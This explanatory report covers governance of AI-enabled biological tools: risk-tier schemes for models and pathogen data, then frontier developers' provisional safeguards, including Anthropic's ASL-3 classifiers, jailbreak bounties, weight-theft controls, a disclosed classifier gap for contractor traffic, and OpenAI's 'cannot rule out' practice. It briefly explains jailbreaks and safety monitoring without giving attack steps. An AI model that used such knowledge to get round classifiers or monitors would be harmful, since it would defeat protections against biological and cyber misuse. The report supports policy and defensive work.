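If they are right, the extra 1.2 percentage points amount to at least 1,200 expected deaths a year, since each epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people. Safeguards that removed nearly all of this added risk would have an *e* close to 1, well above the 0.6 invented for the phage laboratory. Even a fairly expensive set of safeguards would then be worth having before anyone had determined the size of the risk.

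That estimate is more hopeful than the evidence on individual safeguards would suggest, given how easily people can retrain open models or find a chatbot that doesn't refuse. Safeguards can work better together than any one does alone, because an attacker has to get past all of them, and DNA screening still applies to someone who used an open model. But the forecast relies on expert judgement, and experts aren't always the most accurate forecasters. When the Forecasting Research Institute later asked people to predict the results of the Active Site trial, generalist "superforecasters", chosen for their past accuracy, did better than specialists in biosecurity or virology.

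## How do phased schemes tie safeguards to assessed risk?

Safeguards differ so much in burden and effect that few people would apply the same ones to every model. A phased scheme sorts models into tiers after a fairly quick judgement of risk and applies the burdensome safeguards only to the upper tiers. Large AI companies do this with capability thresholds, but the most detailed schemes are for biological AI models. Four of these schemes cover different stages: a review before training, rules on who may use the model, a grading of its training data, and an index that scores finished tools.

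### A review before training

Hanke and colleagues treat a biological model as beneficial unless there is a specific reason for concern, so most projects would never go to review. A model would go to review if either of two triggers applied. The capability trigger applies if the developers can reasonably expect the model to have a "capability of concern", such as predicting which mutations would help a virus spread, infect new hosts or escape immunity. Helping someone get past DNA suppliers' screening also counts as one. The data trigger applies if the developers plan to train on pathogen data above the lowest Biosecurity Data Level.

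At a university, the lead researcher would flag the model, and an institutional review board would then help review it. Funders could also start a review when they read the grant application, and companies would need an ethics board. The reviews would be voluntary at first. If they proved useful and workable, Hanke and colleagues would make them compulsory for models that could contribute to a pandemic.

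The reviewers first assess the risk, using Hanke and colleagues' list of things that should raise or lower the score rather than a formula. The score rises with the number and severity of dangerous capabilities, the chance that the model will have them, the range of pathogens they would work on, and the amount and quality of pathogen data. Some criteria deal with marginal risk. Reviewers should look harder at a model that might outperform every public one, or that learns from data nobody else has, because other people couldn't easily build a copy.

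A separate review covers the benefits, which biologists have much less practice in scoring. For this review, Hanke and colleagues borrow from a RAND tool for laboratory research. Reviewers would consider whether the model could improve vaccines, treatments, diagnostics or pathogen monitoring, how soon, and by how much compared with existing methods. They would also consider whether a less dangerous approach could bring similar benefits, so a model that promised a better vaccine could still score poorly if a safer model could help produce one too.

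The reviewers then combine the two scores into one, taking into account any important considerations the scores leave out. Hanke and colleagues don't say how much weight each score should get or what total should cause concern, and they acknowledge that this needs more research. For now, two boards could follow the procedure faithfully and reach different decisions on the same model.

If the combined score is worrying, the reviewers recommend safeguards in proportion to it. Reviewing this early lets them recommend leaving data out or penalising harmful sequences during training, which developers can't do once the model is finished. They can also tell the group to budget for a server, or to omit sensitive methods from its paper. Safeguards that apply after training can depend on test results through an if-then commitment. The forecast therefore only has to be good enough to choose the early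 safeguards and decide what the developers should test later.

### Why a declared purpose helps

Hanke and colleagues think reviewers can judge many biological models in advance, because developers state the intended ability in the project plan and reviewers can assume the project will succeed. US policy on risky pathogen research similarly required scientists to anticipate what an experiment might produce before doing it. General-purpose models have no comparable statement, and some of their abilities are unplanned, so their developers rely mainly on testing the finished model.

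There is also a practical reason. Biological models vary so much that no single set of tests or filters would suit them all, and some tests need laboratory work with harmless organisms. Most developers are academics who can't easily pay for laboratory work, but they can write down what a model is for at very little cost.

However, a model's stated purpose doesn't cover everything it can do. Reviewers of an influenza antibody project, for example, would have to notice for themselves that the model could also help the virus. The forecast is most reliable when the intended use is the dangerous ability, as with a model built to predict immune escape.

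### Who may use the model

NTI's managed access framework applies once there is a model to share. Carter and Butchello developed it from six case studies, interviews with 15 other people and a workshop. The framework has four risk levels, with separate rules for sharing the full model and for letting people use it on a server.

| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use a hosted version |
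|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Broad model of protein or genome sequences, with no laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a common gene-therapy virus that evade immunity, and is unlikely to work on other viruses | Legitimate users with a reason to need it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
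| 4, high | Learned from genomes of high-risk pathogens, with new experiments on what their variants do | Legitimate users with a specific project that requires it | Legitimate users with a reason to need it |

Hosting a model relaxes the requirements by one level, because the host can monitor its use. Google DeepMind already does something similar with AlphaFold 3. Anyone can use a hosted version, but only people with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation may download the weights.

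To establish that a user is identifiable and legitimate, the developer would check an email address or phone number and look for a link to a relevant institution or group. Users who must have a reason for access would also have to confirm their identity, perhaps on a video call, and show that they belong to the scientific community, for example with publications. For a specific project, the developer might ask for grant documents or contact a colleague. Carter and Butchello took these checks from DNA suppliers, which often require more, such as a biosafety officer's signature, when the DNA ordered resembles a pathogen's.

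Developers can assign the risk level themselves by judging how much their model could help with any of the misuse scenarios listed for eight kinds of tool. The level may go up if the model was trained on new experimental data, produces designs unlike anything in nature, or works across many organisms.

Carter and Butchello don't present this as a full risk assessment. They write that a good one would also require knowledge of how people develop bioweapons, where they get stuck, and who might want to try. Many developers lack the experts and money for such an assessment, so the guidance is for people who must decide without one.

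NTI bases its risk levels on what a model can do and sets access rules afterwards. Hanke and colleagues instead include planned openness and safeguards in the risk score. Their score is closer to the real risk, but it is easier to misread. A developer could promise to restrict a model, receive a low score for that promise, and later cite the score as a reason to publish the weights.

The phage laboratory's genome model fits the level 2 example fairly well, so the laboratory could give the weights to anyone with a credible institutional connection, under a licence that allowed sharing only with similar users. This is more permissive than withholding the weights until a full test. But if the laboratory later made some of the phages and they worked, the level might rise when outsiders already had the weights.

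### Grading the data

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sets out five Biosecurity Data Levels, which are unrelated to the biosafety levels that laboratories use. Each level groups data by what an AI model could learn from it and comes with proposed controls on who can get the data.

| Level | What the data could teach a model | Proposed access control |
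|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | None |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes, such as animals, plants and fungi | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive outside a host or evade detection | Accredited identity |
| 3 | How viruses likely to infect humans spread, cause disease, escape immunity or resist treatment | Approval of the intended use, in a trusted research environment |
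| 4 | Which variants of likely pandemic viruses spread better, do more damage or escape immunity better than known natural strains | Screening of users beforehand, in a more closely monitored environment |

Raw viral sequences belong to level 1. The higher levels mostly cover laboratory measurements of what viruses and their mutations do. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that these measurements teach a model more about dangerous properties than sequences do, because cells and organisms are too complicated for anyone to predict such properties easily from a genome.

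They acknowledge that this assumption may fail. Several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and the levels would need revision if broad models learned to do this well. Some of the group took part in an experiment suggesting that sequences matter a good deal. Further training on viruses that infect humans made Evo 2 better at predicting which variants of the Covid-19 virus escape immunity.

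The proposed controls would cover only newly created data, not existing public databases. Lead researchers would classify their data before collecting it, and a committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, and researchers could appeal.

Bloomfield and colleagues would also lift the restrictions for a pathogen causing a serious outbreak. The exemption would have to take effect very quickly, because open data helps vaccine developers most in the first weeks of an outbreak. A new virus is also likely to interest anyone who wants to misuse it during those weeks.

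### Scoring finished tools

RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published the Global Risk Index in September 2025. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, reports that the assessors found 1,131 tools in eight categories and chose 57 for closer assessment. They rated each tool's capabilities for misuse, maturity and availability, and combined the ratings into one score. According to Hanke and colleagues, the capability ratings run from "very low" to "critical" and depend partly on which properties of a pathogen the tool could alter.

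RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rates 13 of the 57 tools Red, which indicates high concern. Another 15 were Amber and needed individual follow-up, and the remaining 29 required no immediate action. The index is the source of the figure, cited by Bengio and colleagues, that 23% of the leading tools have high misuse potential. That share can't be applied to all 1,131 tools, because the 57 were chosen from the most advanced.

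Zakaria presents the index as a way to decide which tools deserve deeper assessment, so a Red rating is not a finding that a tool is dangerous. Most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research, so a fixed list goes out of date quickly. RAND is now building an observatory that will rate new tools as they emerge. It also plans a calculator that lets developers score their own models, but doesn't intend the result to serve as a safety certificate.

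### An immune-escape predictor under all four schemes

EVEScape is a good test case because it predicts which viral mutations will evade the immune system, which vaccine developers want to know and an attacker might too. Suppose a university group proposed a new model with the same purpose and hoped to post the weights. One version would train only on published sequences of human viruses. The other would also train on the group's own laboratory measurements of how well various mutations escape antibodies. None of the schemes' developers has published a decision on such a proposal, so the outcomes below are estimates based on the schemes' criteria.

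| Scheme | Published sequences only | With new laboratory data |
|---|---|---|
| Review before training | Both triggers apply; approval likely, with managed access | Higher risk score; stronger case for a trusted research environment |
| NTI's framework | Probably level 3 | Probably level 4 |
| Biosecurity Data Levels | Level 1, but no new controls because the data is already public | Level 3 or 4, with strict control of the new data |
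| Global Risk Index | Possibly Red if the model is mature and widely available | Possibly Red, with a higher capability rating if the data improves the model |

The group's project would meet the capability trigger in Hanke and colleagues' review because its purpose is to predict escape. Hanke and colleagues cite an expert ranking that placed escape prediction among the most concerning capabilities. The project would also score well on benefits if the model could warn of new variants or help choose vaccine targets. Leaving out the viral data would ruin the model, so the reviewers would have to rely on access controls. If the training data were public, they would have less reason to make those controls strict, because someone else could train a similar model.

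NTI's level 3 example is a model that helps a harmless gene-therapy virus evade immunity. A model for human viruses is more worrying, but without new experiments it doesn't quite match the level 4 example. At level 3, the group could host the model for anyone who passed a basic identity and affiliation check. It couldn't post the weights publicly, but it could share them with users who also had a good reason to need them, provided those users didn't pass them on.

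The data levels give the oddest result, because the version of the model that learns from published sequences would face no new control, even though its purpose is close to what level 4 is meant to guard against. If that version worked well, it would have learned what mutations do without laboratory measurements, a problem that Bloomfield and colleagues concede. Hanke and colleagues avoid this gap by using the data levels as only one of their triggers.

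In *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026) note that the Global Risk Index doesn't name the tools it rates, and they interpret this as a precaution against helping attackers. RAND does disclose that several Red tools can, for example, predict mutations that may let a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. A model like EVEScape might therefore be rated Red, but outsiders can't check or challenge its rating.

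All four schemes would flag the model in at least one version, and none would lead directly to a ban. They differ mainly in the outcome for the group. A review board would set negotiated conditions, NTI's table would impose a fixed access rule, the data levels would place controls on some of the group's data, and the index would lead to a recommendation for further study.

### How much assessment a tier needs

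Phased schemes still require someone to characterise the risk at least roughly before putting a model in a tier, but they make this initial assessment much smaller. To apply Hanke and colleagues' triggers, a developer needs to know only what the model is for and what data it will learn from, both of which are in the project plan. The developer doesn't have to estimate how likely the harm is or who would cause it.

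The decision model shows why this may be enough. With the values invented earlier, a provisional safeguard was worth having if the chance that an AI model was dangerous exceeded about 3.3%. Suppose 20 of 1,000 planned AI models are dangerous, and a screening question flags 18 of them along with 98 harmless ones.

| | Models | Dangerous | Share dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before screening | 1,000 | 20 | 2.0% |
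| Flagged | 116 | 18 | 15.5% |
| Not flagged | 884 | 2 | 0.2% |

Before screening, the safeguard isn't worth putting on every model. Afterwards, it is clearly worth putting on the flagged models, and only those. The decision would be the same whether the right figure for the flagged group is 10% or 20%, so nobody has to find out which. A coarse screen can therefore replace a full characterisation at the start, although a later assessment may still be valuable for removing safeguards from the 98 harmless models.

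A broader screen would miss fewer dangerous models but flag many more harmless ones. If it caught 19 of the 20 dangerous models and also flagged 294 harmless ones, catching that one extra dangerous model would raise the number of reviews from 116 to 313. This is why Hanke and colleagues want narrow triggers.

The screen is less reassuring for open weights. If developers may post the weights of every model it doesn't flag, the two dangerous models it misses will be permanently available. The most important boundary in NTI's framework is therefore the lowest, between levels 1 and 2. If a developer puts a level 2 model in level 1, anyone can download it. Putting a level 3 model in level 2 gives the weights to some people who should have faced more checks, but the developer still knows who they are.

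Governments could also tie their responses to thresholds. *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Lee, 2026) applies the if-then idea to public policy by matching hazardous capabilities to responses, including steps that would prepare policymakers for further advances.

Supporters of assessing risk first could object that placing a model in a tier doesn't show that it poses any marginal risk. Hanke and colleagues partly answer this objection by having reviewers compare a model with those already public. NTI's criteria address it only indirectly, by treating new experimental data as a sign that a model may have unique abilities. A laboratory could therefore face level 3 checks on a model that was no better than a free one. Adding a question about existing models to the framework would be simple.

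Without tiers, full assessments would still be rare. Most of the people in NTI's case studies believed that their tools or data posed some risk, but many had decided what to do case by case, with little guidance. A rough set of levels would at least give them a common starting point.

### Will reviewers agree?

To help reviewers agree on what is "reasonably anticipated", Hanke and colleagues suggest standard criteria with worked examples, reviewer training, and at least two independent reviewers for each case. They also propose an anonymised registry of decisions, which would show how often reviewers disagree and which criteria cause the disagreement. None of this has been tried on real biological models, so nobody knows how consistent the reviews would be.

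Bloomfield and colleagues criticise the phrase "reasonably anticipated" as too vague, citing its use in earlier US rules on pathogen research, but they use it themselves to define every data level above 0. They expect the Pathogen Data Board to replace these definitions with specific lists of virus families, types of data and quantities. Researchers could then classify most datasets by checking the lists. Until those lists exist, Hanke and colleagues' data trigger is only somewhat more objective than their capability trigger.

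The two groups share two members but disagree on who should decide. Hanke and colleagues would start with researchers, their institutions and their funders, while recognising that all three may have reasons to play down a risk. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that institutions and funders can be objective enough about research they support, and want a neutral body to enforce the rules. Self-review could begin sooner, but if the score decides whether a project needs an expensive server, a developer who scores a model just below the threshold deserves some suspicion.

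More precise numbers wouldn't necessarily help. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes its risk tiers as a heuristic for coordinating governance, rather than a validated scoring system. The same could be said of the other schemes' tiers, because no one has checked whether models in higher tiers cause more harm. The tiers can still be useful if the safeguards attached to them are easy to adjust, but they are a poor basis for permanently banning a model.

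### Foundation models that outgrow their tier

Broad foundation models are harder to place in a phased scheme because their developers may not foresee what they can do. Evo 2, for example, could have passed an early review and caused concern later. Its training data probably would not have set off the data trigger because it excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, but later training on human viruses restored some of the missing ability.

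Hanke and colleagues want reviewers to consider whether someone could easily modify a model in this way. Bloomfield and colleagues would instead restrict the data needed for the modification, which they think would make open release less worrying. Restricting data could work for new laboratory measurements, but it can't do much about viral sequences already in public databases.

A model's risk can also change without anyone modifying it. Zakaria warns that the risk changes fundamentally when people connect biological tools to general-purpose AI that can plan and reason. The Frontier Model Forum describes AI agents that use external tools and carry out complex workflows on their own. An agent might combine a structure predictor, a sequence designer and an experiment planner, each rated low-risk. Scoring the tools separately could miss what they can do together.

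Carter and Butchello expect people to revise risk levels as technology advances, but a revision can only change access to copies the developer still controls. A cautious developer could therefore place a broad model one level higher than its score suggests, then lower the level after testing. The phage laboratory would at first keep the weights private and host the model for identified users. This would burden the laboratory more than the level 2 rules, but the laboratory could relax the restriction later.

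### Developers who don't take part

An accurate risk tier has no effect if the developer ignores it. The 1,131 tools in the Global Risk Index came from 76 countries, and the 57 finalists from 24. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* argues that self-regulation is less likely to succeed among many scattered research groups than among the handful of companies that make the leading language models. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, considers voluntary safeguards insufficient and calls for clear triggers for action before a crisis.

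A scheme could still do some good without covering everyone. More than 60% of the Red tools in the index are open source, so attackers may be able to download one from a well-meaning research group instead of building their own. If funders persuaded such groups to check their users, an attacker would lose some of the easiest options, although a state with its own biologists could build a replacement. Hanke and colleagues think even provisional reviews of the highest-risk models would be a substantial improvement on none.

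Data controls may constrain groups that rules for models would miss. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that biological data is relatively expensive to produce and requires expertise, while AI is becoming easier for everyone to use. A group outside the scheme could train a model cheaply but would struggle to repeat thousands of laboratory measurements. The controls would have to cover privately funded scientists as well as those with government grants, and other leading countries would need similar rules, because a single open copy of a dataset would let anyone bypass the controls on it.

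Research funders and journals are well placed to bring academics into a phased scheme, but according to Carter and Butchello, most scientific journals and many funders require researchers to make their data and tools openly available. Some people in the case studies had to negotiate with publishers over what they could withhold. Carter and Butchello also found that a group with few resources and high staff turnover could struggle to maintain even a simple registration check. They want funders to provide free or cheap hosting to developers who follow the access rules. That would remove the phage laboratory's main expense in keeping its weights private, as long as the journal agreed to publish the paper without them.

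## What happens when assessment and safeguards run in parallel?

The companies that make the leading chatbots began with phased schemes, under which they would use test results to decide when to strengthen safeguards. By 2025 they often couldn't tell whether their best models had crossed a threshold, so they applied the stricter safeguards and kept testing. Their experience is the best evidence available on the parallel approach, although most of it comes from the companies' own accounts.

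### The original if-then commitments

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023 and built it on if-then commitments. Crossing a threshold would trigger a set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-2 was the baseline and included training models to refuse dangerous requests. ASL-3 added stronger defences against misuse and theft. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it better understood what such capable models would be like.

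The safeguards had to be ready by the time a model reached the threshold. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, explains that Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't have them ready in time. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and Anthropic names OpenAI and Google DeepMind as the first.

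Anthropic also hoped that evidence that a model had crossed a threshold would help persuade competitors to adopt similar safeguards and governments to require them. This plan depended on the assessment giving a clear result.

Clear results were hard to get from the start. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability out of some tests. The policy had also called for a sixfold "scaling buffer" between current models and a threshold, but staff couldn't predict such a margin with confidence.

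In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance to trigger stricter safeguards. Staff instead had to make the case that a model was far enough below each threshold, and if they couldn't, the stricter safeguards were required. Doubt about a model's risk therefore became a reason to apply them, whereas a danger that the old tests missed would not have triggered them.

### Claude Opus 4 and ASL-3

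Anthropic first applied this rule to Claude Opus 4. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had judged that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below this threshold. But Sonnet 3.7 had shown some improvement on tasks used as stand-ins for biological weapons work, so the company decided to release its next leading model under ASL-3 even if nobody had established that the model needed it.

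Anthropic gave two reasons. It wanted to have the safeguards ready before they became necessary, and it expected to need practice in refining them.

Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the stand-in tests, and some outside testers reported that it behaved unlike any model they had tried. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4, tested at the same time, did not come close to the threshold. Anthropic still hadn't determined whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 safeguards, and it observed that classifying a model takes longer the closer the model is to a threshold. In May 2025 it released Opus 4 with those safeguards and continued the evaluation.

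Anthropic did establish before the release that Opus 4 didn't need the even stricter ASL-4 safeguards. A parallel scheme therefore still requires some assessment before release, to establish that the provisional safeguards are strong enough for the worst plausible result.

The classifiers that block dangerous exchanges were the main new safeguard, and at first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also reviewed conversations afterwards with slower, more accurate monitors. It paid people who reported jailbreaks, which are ways of wording requests to get round a model's defences, and hired firms to search for them on public forums and black markets. It planned to retrain the classifiers against a new jailbreak within days or weeks.

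Anthropic used more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the weights. For example, two people had to authorise any access. The company also began limiting how fast data could leave the computers that held the weights. Because the weights are very large, a thief would need a long time to copy them out at the limited speed, which would give security staff a chance to notice.

In the same month, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The company reasoned that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one through a jailbreak than through theft. The argument fits its threat model, but the timing looks convenient because Anthropic relaxed the standard just before having to meet it.

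Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the safeguards if it concluded that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold. It could then go back to running the model under ASL-2.

### Did Anthropic lift the safeguards?

Anthropic has not announced any such conclusion about Opus 4, and its log of policy changes contains none through May 2026. Later models have since made the question less relevant. In spring 2026 the company assessed Claude Mythos Preview and, according to *CB Threat Models*, a third-party summary, found that it had "likely crossed" the threshold for helping non-experts make known chemical or biological weapons. This finding is the closest available answer, but it concerns a much more capable model than Opus 4.

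The provisional safeguards have meanwhile become standard. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 states that all the company's recent frontier models have the ASL-3 classifiers. In the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections. The policy lets the company change the details if the replacements are at least as robust.

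Anthropic has adjusted the safeguards often. It made the classifiers much cheaper to run, narrowed the extra biology filter on Fable 5, which was too broad at launch, and automated the search for jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports a comparison of the automated system with the public reward schemes the company ran on its biological classifiers between April and September 2026. Anthropic had wanted the system to match or beat the schemes' outside participants by January 2027, and declared the goal met in October 2026.

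The safeguards also had a gap that Anthropic disclosed only in August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers did not run on contractors' traffic from May 2025 until April 2026. Contractors are a smaller group than the public and more is known about them, so the gap was less dangerous than a public one would have been. But provisional safeguards still need checking as much as the model does, because anyone who read the announcement in May 2025 would probably have assumed that the classifiers covered contractors.

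### OpenAI's "cannot rule out" practice

OpenAI began doing the same thing in the summer of 2025. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model has "High" biological capability if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI applied the High safeguards to ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that can use a computer, without definitive evidence that the agent met this threshold. It did the same with GPT-5 and described the decision as precautionary.

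In its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, OpenAI said in general terms that it had treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence. The company offers this as an example of a safety margin it has used, not quite as a promise for every future model.

The framework covers foreseeable risks of severe harm, including a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It has three tiers of ability for biological, chemical and similar weapons, for cybersecurity and for loss of control over a model, but none yet for harmful manipulation.

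| | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | Little advantage over public information, or minor help to experts | Help equivalent to public resources, or material help with known methods of attack |
| Tier 2 | Meaningful help for a novice making a known threat | Removes bottlenecks that keep small groups from attacking at scale |
| Tier 3 | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological one without human help | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack alone |

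If a model's risk is still unacceptable after safeguards, OpenAI commits not to deploy it until it has added more safeguards. For each model it approves, staff must record why the remaining risk is acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that reasoning. A parallel scheme needs such a record to show which new findings should change the safeguards.

OpenAI does not say what probability of danger counts as "ruled out". In the decision model, a light filter was worth applying at a one-in-300 chance of danger, whereas a burdensome vetting scheme needed a chance of one in three. A 5% chance is not ruled out, so a developer who followed the practice literally would apply both measures, although only the filter would be worth it. The practice suits safeguards that burden users lightly, but it is a poorer guide to burdensome ones unless the possible losses are so large that even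 a small chance of them justifies the burden.

### Restricted releases

As models improved at hacking, companies began to limit who could use their most dangerous abilities.

| Model | What the developer concluded | Who could use it at first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, March 2026 | Treated as High in cybersecurity | The public, with cyber safeguards |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, June 2026 | Able to help with known biological weapons; probably below the threshold for novel ones | Vetted partners for Mythos 5; the public for Fable 5 |
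| GPT-5.6 family, July 2026 | Treated as High in biology and cybersecurity | Trusted partners, then the public |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Critical in cybersecurity | The public for defensive tasks; selected testers for advanced ones |

The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the model as OpenAI's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability. OpenAI had developed the approach on GPT-5.3 Codex, a model for programmers. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) shows that by July OpenAI was treating all three GPT-5.6 models the same way, including the cheapest. OpenAI had shown the US government its plans beforehand and, at the government's request, began with a preview for a small group of partners, whose names it shared with officials. It continued testing during the preview.

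GPT-6 Astra went through a similar process at a higher level. *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the model triggered OpenAI's safety protocols about a month before its release, which led to a pause. OpenAI at first wrote only that it couldn't rule out the Critical level. By the launch on September 3, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that Astra met the Critical threshold. *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (Campus Technology, 2026) reports that the company had added stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model, monitoring and other restrictions.

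Ordinary users could ask Astra to check code for flaws but not to write exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a plan to open advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers and then to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. AISI later tested Astra on its hardest cyber range, and the results supported the Critical rating. The parallel approach did what its supporters want here, since the restrictions were in place before the strongest outside evidence arrived.

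Anthropic made two versions of one model, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. They have the same weights, but Fable 5 has extra classifiers, and tasks they flag as cybersecurity go to the older Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic initially gave Mythos 5, without those classifiers, only to partners in Project Glasswing, who defend important software. This let defenders use the full model without making everyone else wait, but the restriction depends on the partners keeping their access secure.

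In biology, Anthropic used this arrangement while it was unsure of the risk. It judged that Mythos 5 had not reached the threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. If Anthropic had followed OpenAI's practice, it might well have declared the threshold crossed. But it had already blocked most biology on Fable 5 and restricted Mythos 5, so the declaration would have changed fairly little.

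Google appears to do something similar. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, by the analyst firm Futurum, reports that Google keeps the most cyber-capable configurations of Gemini 3.8 Flash behind a separate access tier, and that Anthropic does the same with two recent models.

### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

The provisional safeguards gave Anthropic time to keep testing without withholding its models, and it considered the trade-off reasonable. But its uncertainty about the risk undermined its plan to use the thresholds to persuade others. Anthropic had also kept the details of its biological threat models secret to avoid encouraging misuse, which made its reasoning harder for outsiders to check.

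Anthropic gave two further reasons for replacing the policy in February 2026. Governments had moved slowly and shifted their attention to competitiveness and growth, and the safeguards for later thresholds looked very hard for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited RAND, which considers its own highest security standard for model weights "currently not possible".

Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave companies a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so could bring very expensive safeguards or even a pause. If-then commitments rely on honest assessment but discourage it by penalising companies for unwelcome results.

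### What the new version changed

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could help with novel biological weapons, for example, Anthropic plans to extend protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats. It recommends that the industry adopt stronger protections that can withstand even well-resourced attackers, but says it can't commit to this alone.

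Anthropic also stopped listing safeguards for future levels of capability. It says developers should instead make a "strong argument" that their models won't make catastrophe significantly more likely. The company now publishes a Risk Report on its models and their safeguards every three to six months, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that it doesn't regard as hard commitments.

Anthropic has removed the earlier language implying that it would pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable. It now commits to delay if it has a clear lead in developing highly capable models, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. In April it added a reminder that it may also pause in other circumstances.

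Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July. In May it changed the threshold for novel biological weapons, which now covers models that could substitute for one of the few hundred or so specialists able to develop such weapons. In July it began requiring itself to disclose when it had removed material from a public Risk Report. The July version was still current on December 2, according to Anthropic.

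The restrictions on Mythos 5 look odd because Anthropic's main safety policy has no threshold for cybersecurity. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary written for security specialists, points out that Anthropic's report has no chapter or formal rating for offensive hacking, even though cyber risks account for more of its changes than anything else. Anthropic therefore restricts its most capable model partly because of a danger that the policy doesn't rate. This shows that a developer can apply a strict safeguard without a formal threshold, but outsiders then have no stated condition for when the safeguard should end.

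### A threshold met in advance

In November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had met a threshold concerning the automation of AI research rather than misuse. The threshold applies if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice its normal rate, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the company based its decision on what it expects from future models, not on what it had seen from current ones.

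Zinner explains that faster progress shows up in benchmark scores only after the research that caused it is over, so a company that waits for the scores instead of acting on a forecast will make its safety decisions late. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen, and METR, which reviewed Anthropic's evidence, reported that the company had redacted forecasts for future models. Even the observed acceleration was ambiguous. METR calculated from the unredacted August report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of two, and most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by July 15.

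It isn't yet clear what will follow from the declaration. Anthropic had already finished one of the measures it planned for this threshold, the automated search for jailbreaks, and had started several ambitious security projects. It said in November that it was still evaluating the implications. An early declaration is of limited use while the company is still working out how to respond to it.

### GovAI's assessment and the critics

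Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the February rewrite but became more positive as they studied it. They think dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own commitments without adding comparable transparency. Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

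They are less troubled than others about the pause, because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever carry it out. The old policy already let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. They would rather a company admit its limits than maintain a promise it won't fulfil. They also value the Risk Reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, and note that the company did not lower any safeguard already in place.

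Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he expected some people to be upset by the move away from hard commitments, but that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new policy binds the company to almost nothing. He says it includes no step that Anthropic must pass before a release, and that Anthropic both promises a good argument for safety and decides whether the argument is good. He adds that the policy's conditional commitments leave out the most likely situation, in which a strong competitor has weaker safeguards.

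Mowshowitz's argument is stronger on accountability, because nobody can hold a company to a standard that it interprets for itself. But the old thresholds had a similar weakness once the tests stopped producing clear results, since Anthropic decided what counted as "sufficiently far" below them. Neither version solves the problem that the company assessing the model also sells it.

### Do provisional safeguards become permanent?

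People who favour assessing risk first often suspect that provisional safeguards will become permanent, and the ASL-3 safeguards seem to confirm this. In nine months they went from a precaution for one model to a standing commitment. The reports on OpenAI's later releases also don't mention a return to lighter safeguards, and the High designation spread from its leading models to its cheapest.

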